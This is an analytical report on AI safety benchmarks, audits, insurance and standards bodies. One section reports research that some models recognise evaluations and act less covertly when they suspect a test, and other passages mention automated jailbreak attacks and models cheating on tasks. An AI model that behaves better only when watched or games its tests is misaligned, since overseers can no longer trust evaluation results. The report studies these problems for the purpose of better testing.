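AILuminate has the highest mean score of the 26 benchmarks. Much of its lead comes from longevity, where most academic benchmarks score below 30 because their authors publish everything so that others can repeat the work. AILuminate has improved a lot since version 0.5 in every area except comprehensiveness, which rose by only three points. Comprehensiveness is also its lowest score and the area that matters most for a baseline.

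The ranking is not independent, since several members of the BenchRisk team, including McGregor, also worked on AILuminate, as they disclose. The team also takes benchmark authors at their word about precautions. When five team members separately scored BBQ, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions. Their agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a gap of a few points between two benchmarks isn't meaningful. BenchRisk also counts precautions without comparing a benchmark's results with what happens to users, the kind of comparison the Swedish researchers made for crash ratings.

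Many AI benchmarks have weak construct validity. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Many were meant to measure vague qualities such as harmlessness but didn't define them well, and only about 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models. AILuminate defines its categories in unusual detail, but the definitions don't always match what people mean by safety. The rule about disclaimers is one example. Another is that AILuminate counts only violations and, unlike XSTest, has no harmless prompts to detect a chatbot that refuses everything, though its policy does discourage developers from making a chatbot refuse whole topics.

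Developers can also mislead by choosing which results to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a ranking in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could choose to publish only their best result. If 27 variants are equally good, the highest-scoring one will on average appear about two standard deviations better than it is. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the study.

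With 12,000 prompts, luck alone wouldn't help an AILuminate participant much. If a chatbot had a true rate of 4 per cent, picking the best of 27 runs would lower its score only to about 3.6 per cent. A developer that adjusted the product after every run could gain far more, because it would learn which changes improve the score on the hidden test. BenchRisk is therefore right to give points for limiting the number of runs.

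### What upkeep demands

Even a carefully checked test can contain serious errors. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems. A model writes a repair for each one, and automatic tests check whether it works. The set is called "Verified" because OpenAI paid software developers to screen the problems in 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI re-examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of all 500. Leading models had also seen some of the problems in training.

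A faulty test makes a model look worse than it is and a memorised answer makes it look better, so the total score can seem plausible even when many of the individual results are wrong. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind, in 2026. A consortium would need to budget for such audits every year and pay experts to examine the items that models fail. It would also need them to check a sample of the items that models pass, because nobody reports problems with those.

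Even a test without errors can give very different results depending on the software used to run it. ARC-AGI-3, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. On 3 September 2026 the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard test harness and 99.9 per cent with a second harness, which used features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's working context. The foundation treats the lower score as the one to use for comparisons with other models.

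Both numbers are useful, but for different purposes. A buyer comparing two models needs the same harness for both. Someone who wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack needs the harness with which it performs best, because an attacker will look for one. If a consortium's rules allowed only a standard harness, a dangerous model could pass because the harness limited what it could do. But letting each developer supply its own would give a developer that expected its model to fail a reason to supply a poor one.

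The third task is to notice when a test no longer distinguishes between systems. Most of the 2024 and 2025 models tested on Stanford's HELM Safety benchmarks scored between 0.90 and 0.98, and Stanford HAI doubts that the benchmarks can still detect meaningful differences. AILuminate's moving reference delays this problem because grades depend on the ratio of a system's violation rate to the reference's. But once violation rates are close to zero, the judges' mistakes will outnumber the violations, and the ratio will mainly reflect differences in false alarms.

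### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources. Given a random example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 92 per cent for people. Both models and people found it easier to recognise tests of agents than tests of chat.

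Models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. Covert behaviour became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more frequent when they reduced it. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests. Newer models are unlikely to be worse at recognising them.

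AILuminate is less exposed than most tests to the problem of models behaving differently when they recognise a test. A prompt that asks outright how to defraud pensioners looks the same from a tester as from a fraudster, so a chatbot that refuses the tester will probably refuse the fraudster too. But AILuminate's prompts come from hired writers rather than real conversations, and contrived prompts are easier to spot. The problem is much worse for agents, because a tester has to invent a whole workplace with files, colleagues and a reason for the task, and any of these may look fake.

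### Which risks a common test can cover

A common test can already cover one risk reasonably well, that of a chatbot giving plainly harmful answers to ordinary users in English. The prompts are easy to write and replace, and keeping a set of them hidden makes them harder to memorise. This baseline would be more convincing if the consortium published the jury's error rates, reported the violation rate next to the grade, and added a score for how the chatbot handles harmless requests. The test could extend to other languages once local experts have written both the rules and the prompts.

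A consortium test could probably measure resistance to known jailbreaks if it had a better judge. Resistance to determined attackers is harder to measure with a fixed test because they adapt. In a study for AILuminate, the French company PRISM Eval used a program that improves its own attacks, and success rates rose from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked on one system often did poorly on another. A consortium could therefore fix the attacker's budget instead of the prompts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, takes a similar approach. It estimates the cost of reliably breaking the safeguards of each of four leading models, and the estimates range from $58 to more than $14,000.

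AILuminate's thousand prompts about weapons measure how often a chatbot gives help that breaks the rules, not how much biological or cyber help the underlying model could give someone who had removed its safeguards. A very capable model can have a very low violation rate. Measuring capability takes long tasks, software tools, and experts who can tell a correct answer from a plausible one. The best questions may also be too dangerous to share with a large membership, so a voluntary consortium is poorly placed to hold them.

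Agent behaviour is the hardest to test with fixed tasks. Single prompts and answers can't cover it, and realistic environments are expensive to build. An environment also becomes less useful once models have trained on it or learned to recognise it, and the AI Security Institute's experience with cheating suggests that some models will look for ways round the task. A consortium may therefore do better to standardise the procedure than the tasks. Members could agree to report the harness, the computing budget, the agent's permissions and how often the model mentioned a test in its reasoning, and to let an outsider read a random sample of the full logs. Evaluators could then keep changing the environments while still producing comparable reports.

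## Adoption by developers, buyers and auditors

AI developers already report results on shared tests, but mostly on tests of capability. Stanford HAI compared the published results for one leading 2025 model from each of seven developers. Almost all the developers reported the same capability benchmarks, such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SWE-bench Verified. Across nine benchmarks of safety and related qualities, most results were missing. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the nine, and only GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to jailbreaks.

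AILuminate was not among the nine, and Alibaba was not among the seven developers, so the comparison can't show whether any large developer publishes an AILuminate grade.

Developers describe much of their safety testing in system cards, documents that accompany a new model and explain how the developer tested it. But as Stanford HAI notes, they rarely disclose results on a common set of tests. A system card may show that a new model refuses dangerous requests more often than the previous one without showing whether it refuses them more often than a competitor's model.

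The gap already existed in 2024, when only 17 of the 120 combinations of model and benchmark in a table by Kaiyom and colleagues had a full, current result. They also cite a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. Developers and researchers had used only 12 of them on leading models by March 2024, so a shortage of tests is clearly not what holds developers back. The 2024 and 2026 comparisons cover different benchmarks, so they can't be used to measure a trend.

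Developers seem to adopt a shared test when a good score helps sell the model and customers can compare scores side by side. The test's validity matters less, since nearly every developer reported SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI found how many of its tests rejected correct solutions. Stanford HAI points out that popular ranking sites concentrate on reasoning, coding and mathematics. Part of the reason is that a fairness measure for a hiring tool may make no sense in a hospital. Tests of refusals and jailbreaks apply more widely, but developers vary greatly in whether they report them.

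Voluntary disclosure can also decline. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on what they reveal about their models, rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The 2025 index added companies and changed some questions, so the fall may overstate how much individual developers reduced their disclosure.

### Promises to governments

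In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and share information about risks. The commitment on outside auditors came later and is separate. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator with enough evidence.

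The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI had the highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple had the lowest, 13 per cent. Some indicators show how much depends on what exactly a company promised:

| Indicator | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its models can do | 16 |
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
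| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Tests for all the risks named in the commitments | 2 |
| Has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

All 16 companies got the point for belonging to a forum because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Wang and colleagues did not assume that members shared useful information there, and fewer than half the companies got the next point. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, averaging 17 per cent, with 11 scoring zero.

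A company given a zero may still have kept its promise, because most of the commitments did not require publication and companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements confidential. The scoring also took judgement. Two researchers first scored every item separately and agreed on 75.6 per cent, about halfway between perfect agreement and the 50 per cent expected by chance if each gave a point about half the time. The whole team settled the disagreements, but a difference of one or two points between companies means little.

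Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent and the other companies 41 per cent. This could be because the forum, which has published guidance on such commitments, helps its members, or because its members are large developers that would have done more anyway. The same self-selection problem complicates the studies of Responsible Care.

Companies did much better at labelling AI-generated pictures and sound. Eight of the 16 made models that produce them, and those eight averaged 84 per cent on the relevant indicators. Many followed the technical standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a voluntary industry body, and six of the eight sat on its steering committee. This looks like the compatibility game, because a label is useful only if other companies' software can read it. Labelling also doesn't oblige anyone to delay a model.

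At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish their own frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit in February 2025, and four more signed later. METR counted twelve companies with published policies in 2025, which suggests that most did so. But the Seoul commitments let each company choose its own limits and tests, so even full compliance would not have produced a baseline.

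### What buyers and insurers ask for

Businesses that use AI have become more concerned about its failures. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, the share that considered inaccuracy a relevant risk rose from 60 per cent in 2024 to 74 per cent in 2025. The share with no policies on responsible AI fell from 24 to 11 per cent. Security and risk kept 62 per cent from using AI agents at full scale, by their own account, and 36 per cent named gaps in the tools for controlling agents.

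These answers suggest that there is demand for a credible test, especially for agents. But they don't show that customers ask suppliers for the results of any particular test, which the check on buyers requires. A company worried about inaccuracy could instead have an employee read every answer the AI gives. The survey also had no respondents from China.

Governments could create demand directly because they buy so much. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments require audits of the advanced AI they buy, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence. It lists this among the steps needed to speed up adoption, which implies that such requirements were not yet common. The paper accompanied the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by Miles Brundage, who used to work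 on policy at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) summarised its message as saying that AI companies should not assess their own work.

Insurers could also press developers to test, but first they have to decide what they cover. Some have asked for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to approve or reject these requests quickly. A clear exclusion might help testing, because a developer would then need special cover for AI, and the insurer selling it could demand a test first. If an ordinary policy covers AI only by not mentioning it, the insurer may never ask for a test.

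The AI Underwriting Company, a start-up, is trying something similar to what the fire insurers did with UL. It insures AI agents and has its own standard for them, AIUC-1, which links cover to outside testing. Like the fire insurers, it should eventually lose money if it relies on a poor test, but it can collect premiums for years before a large claim reveals whether the test was any good. Comparing claims from certified and uncertified products would be better evidence that the standard works than growth in certificates or policies, which would show only that it sells. The company also has a commercial interest in the policy debate, and two of its staff helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*.

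A discount alone may be too small to change a developer's mind. If a developer pays $2 million a year for liability insurance, a 10 per cent discount for a tested product saves $200,000, but the cheapest kind of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe costs about $300,000 or more. Refusing to cover untested products would be a much stronger incentive if the developer's customers insist on insurance. Fire insurers could put pressure on building owners this way because few owners wanted to go without cover, but a rich AI company may be able to bear its own losses.

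### The Singapore pilot

Buyers who can choose their own tests often want something other than a general safety score. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a trial in which 17 organisations with generative AI products worked with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation belongs to the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, and the two launched the pilot in February 2025. About half the participants were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including Germany, Britain and the United States.

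Each product had to be in use or intended for use. An outside firm had to test the whole application, not just the language model inside it, and reviewing paperwork did not count as testing. The 13 pairings below show the range of concerns.

| Tester | Organisation | Application | What mattered or what the tester examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advai | Checkmate | Scam and fact checker | Attacks that make it call a fraudulent message genuine |
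| AIDX | Fourtitude | Customer-service chatbot | Offence to Malaysian religious, cultural and racial sensitivities |
| AIDX | Synapxe | Public health assistant | Harmful health content and requests outside its policy |
| AIDX and Aiquris | ultra mAInds | Search of company documents | General content safety |
| Fairly | MIND Interview | Screening of job candidates | Different outcomes by sex and race |
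| Guardrails AI and PRISM Eval | Changi Airport | Visitor chatbot | Invented answers, toxic content and needless refusals |
| Parasoft | NCS | Assistant that rewrites software | Security and coding standards |
| PwC | Standard Chartered | Draft emails to wealth-management clients | False or contradictory statements |
| QuantPi | Unique | Investment research assistant | Whether its search found the right material |
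| Resaro | Tookitaki | Anti-money-laundering assistant | Correct names, dates and amounts, and handling of faulty data |
| SoftServe | Changi General Hospital | Summaries of medical reports | Correct facts and follow-up recommendations |
| Verify AI | An insurer | Road-safety chatbot | Answers to questions generated from its source document |
| Vulcan | A manufacturer | Multilingual staff assistant | Leaks of trade secrets or hidden instructions |

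In the other four, Knovel tested a productivity assistant for HTX, a Singaporean government agency, and LatticeFlow tested a tool that gives investment insights to staff at a European financial firm. PwC tested an internal chatbot at the bank UOB, and Resaro tested a confidential application at the drug company MSD.

Inaccuracy was a concern in 15 of the 17 cases, compared with nine for unsafe content and nine for breaches of rules specific to the application. Testers used general benchmarks in only five cases. In ten they simulated unusual situations, in nine they used test data made for the application, and in seven they attacked it deliberately. (Some used several methods.)

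AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* explains that testers used general benchmarks for risks that many products share, such as toxic content, data disclosure and insecure code, but not to check whether an answer was correct according to an organisation's own documents. No general benchmark could have contained the right answers for Changi General Hospital's patient reports. SoftServe compared the facts the model extracted with a human expert's version, then checked whether the recommendation followed from those facts under the medical guideline. The pilot report notes that getting the number of polyps in a colonoscopy report wrong could invalidate an otherwise good summary.

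This is good evidence that a general test can't replace testing of the application, but it doesn't show that general tests are useless. The participants mostly built tools for staff, and 12 of the 17 products kept a human involved, so an answer that insulted or endangered the public was often not their main worry. The underlying model may already have gone through general safety tests. The testing firms also earn money from tailored work, which gave them a reason to favour it. Singapore AISI, the country's AI safety institute, similarly says that leaderboard benchmarks may be a starting point but are often insufficient for a finished system.

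The pilot can't show how safe the products were either, because the organisers did not seek access to the results. Many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and most testers used a few hundred cases. A product that passed all 300 cases in a test could still have a failure rate of about 1 per cent. Finding suitable test data was a problem in 13 projects. In most of them an evaluator model judged at least some answers, usually alongside human reviewers.

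One mistake in the pilot report shows why customers might want common rules for testers. A co-founder of Guardrails AI writes in the report that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch a failure that occurs 0.01 per cent of the time with 99.99 per cent confidence. But 10,000 independent prompts would have only a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one such failure, and reaching 99.99 per cent would take about 92,000. A customer who relied on the smaller number could be far too confident in a product that showed no failures in testing.

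AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that participants wanted more standardisation, so that two testers would reach the same result on the same system, and that some called for formal accreditation of testing firms. IMDA responded with draft voluntary guidelines on four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, disclosure of data and vulnerability to attack. A shared list of risks is a more modest baseline than a shared set of prompts, but it lets each organisation choose tests that suit its product. Singapore continued to match deployers with testers in the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which it launched in July 2025, as OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) records.

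### What auditors can attest to now

Auditors already certify AI companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 for managing AI within an organisation. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. Auditors don't have to invent a method for each customer, because the standard gives them written requirements to check and fits into an existing system of accredited certifiers. In the survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, 36 per cent of organisations said that the standard influenced their decisions on responsible AI, but the share with certificates could be much smaller.

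The standard covers how an organisation manages AI: who is responsible, how it assesses risks and whether it reviews its own performance. If a company sells a medical chatbot, the auditor can check whether it considered the danger of wrong doses and assigned someone to deal with it. The auditor doesn't have to ask the chatbot for a dose, and the standard sets no maximum rate of wrong answers. A certificate may reassure a customer that the company is organised, but the customer still needs a test of the product. The later audits of Responsible Care were similarly limited and had no visible effect on emissions.

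Brundage and colleagues want much deeper audits. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and estimated cost | What the auditor can examine | What the audit may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of the system, with filters on and off, and some internal information | Abilities that are hard to draw out, and any deliberate concealment |
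| 2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | More of the system's internals, samples of training and test logs, incident records and staff | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data, and any process or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything in level 3, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

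They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible and, even with heavy investment, might not be ready until 2027.

These levels help show what attesting to a consortium's score would involve. An auditor at level 1 can run 1,000 prompts and count the dangerous answers, but largely accepts the company's statements about the system without checking them. At level 2, the auditor also checks that customers get the version that was tested. For a public chatbot, an auditor could avoid part of this check by testing through an ordinary customer account. That wouldn't work for a version with special filters for one hospital, or for a model the developer uses only internally.

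The price may limit adoption even if the method works. A developer with four major releases a year would pay $1.2 million to $2.4 million for level 1 audits of all four. The history of computer benchmarks suggests that a cheap test attracts many more participants. A consortium could therefore ask for its standard test on every release and a deeper audit once a year, although the audit could soon be out of date.

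Brundage and colleagues think that auditing one product can mislead even if every finding is true. A developer may show the auditor a well-protected public chatbot while employees use a more powerful model with fewer restrictions. Or the chatbot may have been safe until an engineer connected it to email. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company, including its computing hardware, its security and how it makes decisions. The Singapore pilot instead supports testing one product in one organisation. The hospital needs to know whether its summaries are right, and it can't learn that from even an excellent report on the developer's security. But only a company-wide audit could find danger in a model that no customer sees.

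### Access, accreditation and liability

Developers worry that deeper audits will expose trade secrets or help thieves steal a model. A secure computing environment can let the auditor run tests without taking a copy of the model, and can keep the developer from seeing the tests. This would help a consortium that now has to send its hidden prompts to the developer's servers. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have taken part in a trial of such a system, but so far only with small models not in commercial use.

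Outsiders also need a way to judge the auditors. The paper proposes accreditation at several levels, with extra endorsements for specialists. It also proposes a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American companies' accounts. Several co-authors work for organisations that test AI or could sell audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, the commercial company that grew out of Merrill's laboratory. They know the work well, but they could benefit if accreditation kept out cheaper competitors. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says the institute wants to make auditing of frontier AI universal, which would require far more auditors than a restrictive scheme might admit.

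Testers can also get into legal trouble for doing their job. Someone who tries to make a chatbot produce malware may violate its terms of use, even if the purpose is to report the weakness. Companies can reduce this risk by inviting outsiders to look for faults, but when Wang and colleagues scored companies on the White House commitment to do so, the average was only 34 per cent and half the companies scored zero. Even an invited auditor may be sued by customers who relied on a mistaken report. Complete immunity would give auditors less reason to be careful, so Brundage and colleagues want legal protection to depend on whether the auditor followed established best practice, which would require that practice to be written down.

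## The bodies now trying to set a common baseline

Several bodies are trying to write down such practice or build the tests auditors would use. Four come from industry. MLCommons announced a Global Assurance Program in February 2026, which would turn its AILuminate benchmark into a testing service with a label. The Frontier Model Forum publishes guidance for leading American developers. The Appia Foundation, launched in June 2026, will write criteria for assessing AI products and their parts. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

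| | MLCommons programme | Frontier Model Forum | Appia Foundation | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members or backers | KPMG, Google, Microsoft, Qualcomm and others | Leading American developers | 13 initial members, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mastercard and Siemens | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning it; wider membership undecided |
| Who votes | Not announced | Member companies | Not announced | Undecided |
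| Who pays | MLCommons members and, presumably, users of the service | Member companies | Presumably members | Not announced |
| What it tests | Answers to hidden prompts | Nothing; it writes guidance | Nothing itself; its criteria will cover models, systems, applications and processes | Undecided; it may only support others' tests of frontier models |
| Who attests | MLCommons, after an official test | Nobody | Third parties | Auditors certified by the authority |
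| What follows a failure | Presumably a bad label | Nothing | Left to buyers, insurers and regulators | Not announced |
| Chinese participation | A Chinese-language test in development, but no Chinese company among the named backers | None | None among the initial members | None reported |

None of the four bodies has announced a penalty for a developer whose product fails. The expected sanction in the joining condition would therefore have to come from someone else, as it did for web certificates and electrical goods.

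### A testing service with a label

MLCommons presents its programme as supplying what ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. A company certified under that standard for how it manages AI could use the programme to measure the model itself.

The programme has three parts. A testing service would let developers run AILuminate's private benchmarks before a release, first as practice while engineers are still adjusting the model and then as an official test with a verified result. A risk label would summarise the result for non-specialists, such as purchasing departments. A regional framework would help people build versions of the benchmark for particular languages, regions and industries.

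If Harbaugh and Rasmusen are right about coarse grades, the label should attract more participants than a detailed score would. But developers have to order the official test, so one that did badly on the practice test can choose not to. MLCommons could prevent this by grading public chatbots without waiting for an order, as Euro NCAP does with cars.

MLCommons also encourages organisations that buy AI to use its benchmarks and labels when they assess suppliers. This is probably the most important part of the plan, because suppliers that don't publish results would risk losing sales. The backers have mixed interests, since Google and Microsoft sell models that would be graded for the label, and KPMG sells assurance services and could earn money from customers who need help with the results.

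MLCommons has worked on AILuminate with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation since 2024, including on tests in other languages. AILuminate is based on the assumption that one general test is useful to many customers, but testers in the foundation's pilot mostly did without general benchmarks. The regional framework could combine the two approaches by letting a Singaporean hospital and a French bank add their own tests to a common core.

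But local versions would make the label harder to interpret. If the Hindi test has different prompts, a different judge and a different reference system from the French one, a Good in Hindi may represent a much higher or lower rate of dangerous answers than a Good in French. The crash-rating programmes have the same problem with their stars. Naming the test version on the label would at least warn customers not to compare grades from different versions.

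### Evidence that passes down the supply chain

Most companies that sell AI products didn't train the models those products use. A small firm might take OpenAI's model, connect it to a database of medical guidelines and sell the result to hospitals. If a hospital wants evidence of safety, the firm can test its own additions, but it knows little about how OpenAI trained or protected the model.

The Appia Foundation wants companies that build on a model to be able to reuse the evidence from that model's assessment. According to its host, the Linux Foundation (2026), it will publish specifications in modules, and each company will be assessed only on the modules that fit its role, its component and the rules it is subject to. OpenAI would show that its model meets the relevant modules, the medical firm would reuse that evidence, and an assessor would look only at what the firm had added. The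 specifications build on ISO/IEC standards and have two layers, one with requirements and guidance and the other with the material needed to assess them.

The savings could be large. Suppose ten firms build products on the same model, a proper test of the model costs $500,000, and a test of each firm's additions costs $50,000. The total would be $5.5 million if every firm paid for both tests, but $1 million if they shared the evidence about the model. These figures are invented, but the saving grows with the number of firms, and popular models have thousands of business customers.

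If the assessor of the model overlooks a weakness, all ten products relying on the shared evidence inherit it, and nobody further down the chain has a reason to check again. Appia's modules will also have to specify exactly which changes to a model's instructions or tools invalidate the old evidence. The Singapore pilot suggests that this list would be long, because most of its participants' concerns depended on the application.

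Appia's membership is more promising than its specifications, which barely exist yet. The 13 initial members include AI developers, industrial companies that build AI into their products, the testing company Nemko and Armilla AI, which sells AI insurance. Armilla's chief executive said at the launch that AI systems become easier to insure when people can assess them against credible shared criteria. Mastercard, also a member, already helps enforce a voluntary standard on shops through its contracts with banks. If companies like these refused products that lacked Appia evidence, developers would have to take the criteria seriously, but none has publicly promised to do so. The initial members do not include Anthropic, Meta or any Chinese developer.

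The Frontier Model Forum has a narrower role. It has drafted a severity rating for jailbreaks, which could help companies agree on how urgently to fix a known weakness. The rating doesn't set a standard for how hard companies must look for weaknesses.

### The planned Standards Authority

The fourth body would come closest to regulating its members. Hassabis had proposed a similar body in July 2026, one that would eventually become compulsory. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the idea.

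The companies at first wanted the federal government to oversee the body. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, says the White House considered a regulator run jointly with industry and drafted an executive order. The order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new regulation. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) says it stalled because it had too little support inside the administration. Both explanations could be true. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more.

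Farrell and Simcoe's model suggests that this decision was damaging, because the White House could have been the neutral party that breaks deadlocks. Telling the companies to reach consensus first gives any company that prefers no rules a reason to keep disagreeing.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. Nine days later The Information published the details. The planned functions, as 李 lists them, are:

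- supporting tests by third parties before a model's release
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors.

These functions would fill gaps. Developers have no common format for reporting incidents, and the auditors in Brundage and colleagues' proposal would need somebody to certify them. The third function might be the most useful in the short term, because the promises companies made to the White House and at Seoul were vague enough to keep in very different ways.

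The working group hasn't decided whether the authority should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, already does some of this work. Some members of the group think CAISI lacks the resources to test increasingly complex models and want to add tests to those it already runs. Two bodies could easily end up testing the same model for the same risks with different harnesses, and the developer could then quote the better result.

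It is also unclear who would have to take part, since "frontier model" has no agreed definition. The group doesn't expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in the first round, though it might add them later if their models reach some threshold of capability. The best open Chinese models are only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so a threshold set at today's frontier might cover them within a year. The authority would then have rules for models whose developers had no part in writing the rules and no obligation to follow them.

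Some people in the industry fear that the authority will become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open models. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum complained to The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another organisation. Two of the candidates for scientific adviser know the subject extremely well, but their connections to these companies are a problem. Beth Barnes runs METR, which evaluates the companies' models, and Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and also advises CAISI. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list of possible leaders.

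There is no good evidence that the authority exists yet. The companies hoped to launch it at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. On 2 December Ramzanali and Lenhart mentioned a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA only as one of several suggested ideas, which is hard to reconcile with one news aggregator's claim that the authority opened in October. Its enforcement powers are unknown, but without a law behind it, it couldn't expel a firm from the industry as FINRA can.

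### Governments testing together

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name in December 2025. By then Britain had replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and the United States had turned its institute into CAISI. The new name suits the network's work, because its members can't set pass levels for one another and their joint exercises have mostly been about how to measure.

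For the first exercise, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They measured its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it made things up when answering questions about a given text. Since the model was open, each institute could run the same version. Even so, they found that small differences in method could change the results.

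The second exercise tested two open models in ten languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. Singapore's institute led it, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. More than 6,000 newly translated prompts covered privacy, violent crime, nonviolent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. People and an evaluator model both judged the answers.

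The effectiveness of the models' safeguards varied by language, and so did the reliability of the evaluator model. These two problems are easy to confuse. If a chatbot breaks the rules in 5 per cent of its answers in both English and Telugu, and the evaluator catches every violation but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of acceptable answers in English and 10 per cent in Telugu, the chatbot's measured violation rate will be 6.9 per cent in English and 14.5 per cent in Telugu. A regulator in India might conclude that the chatbot is twice as dangerous in Telugu, although the whole difference comes from the evaluator's errors.

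Human reviewers needed clearer instructions to judge answers consistently. Translators also had to adapt prompts to local circumstances, because a literal translation of a question about American tax fraud may be grammatical in Kiswahili but not something a Kenyan would ask.

In 2025 the network turned to testing agents. One group, led by Singapore, tested whether agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud, and another, led by Britain, tested their cyber abilities. Because testing agents was so new, the participants focused more on problems with the method than on the models' scores.

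These exercises suggest that a global baseline will be hard to achieve. The institutes struggled to make their results comparable even though they were cooperating, had no products to sell and often used open models. Competing companies would have stronger reasons to choose test settings that suit them, but also to find the flaws in each other's tests, as the chip makers in MLPerf do.

The exercises also support standardising the procedure before the score. If each institute records the harness, the settings, the translation and the judge's error rate in the same way, others can work out why two results differ. OpenAI hopes, more ambitiously, that national institutes will establish shared methods and recognise trusted evidence. A developer could then show a Japanese regulator the British institute's test results without repeating the test. The second exercise suggests that this would be reasonable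 for a test of cyber skills but risky for a test of how a chatbot answers in Japanese.

### ISO/IEC and China

The international standards organisations are slower and have a wider membership. Each participating country has one vote in SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. China and the United States both take part. Companies such as OpenAI contribute through experts but have no vote of their own.

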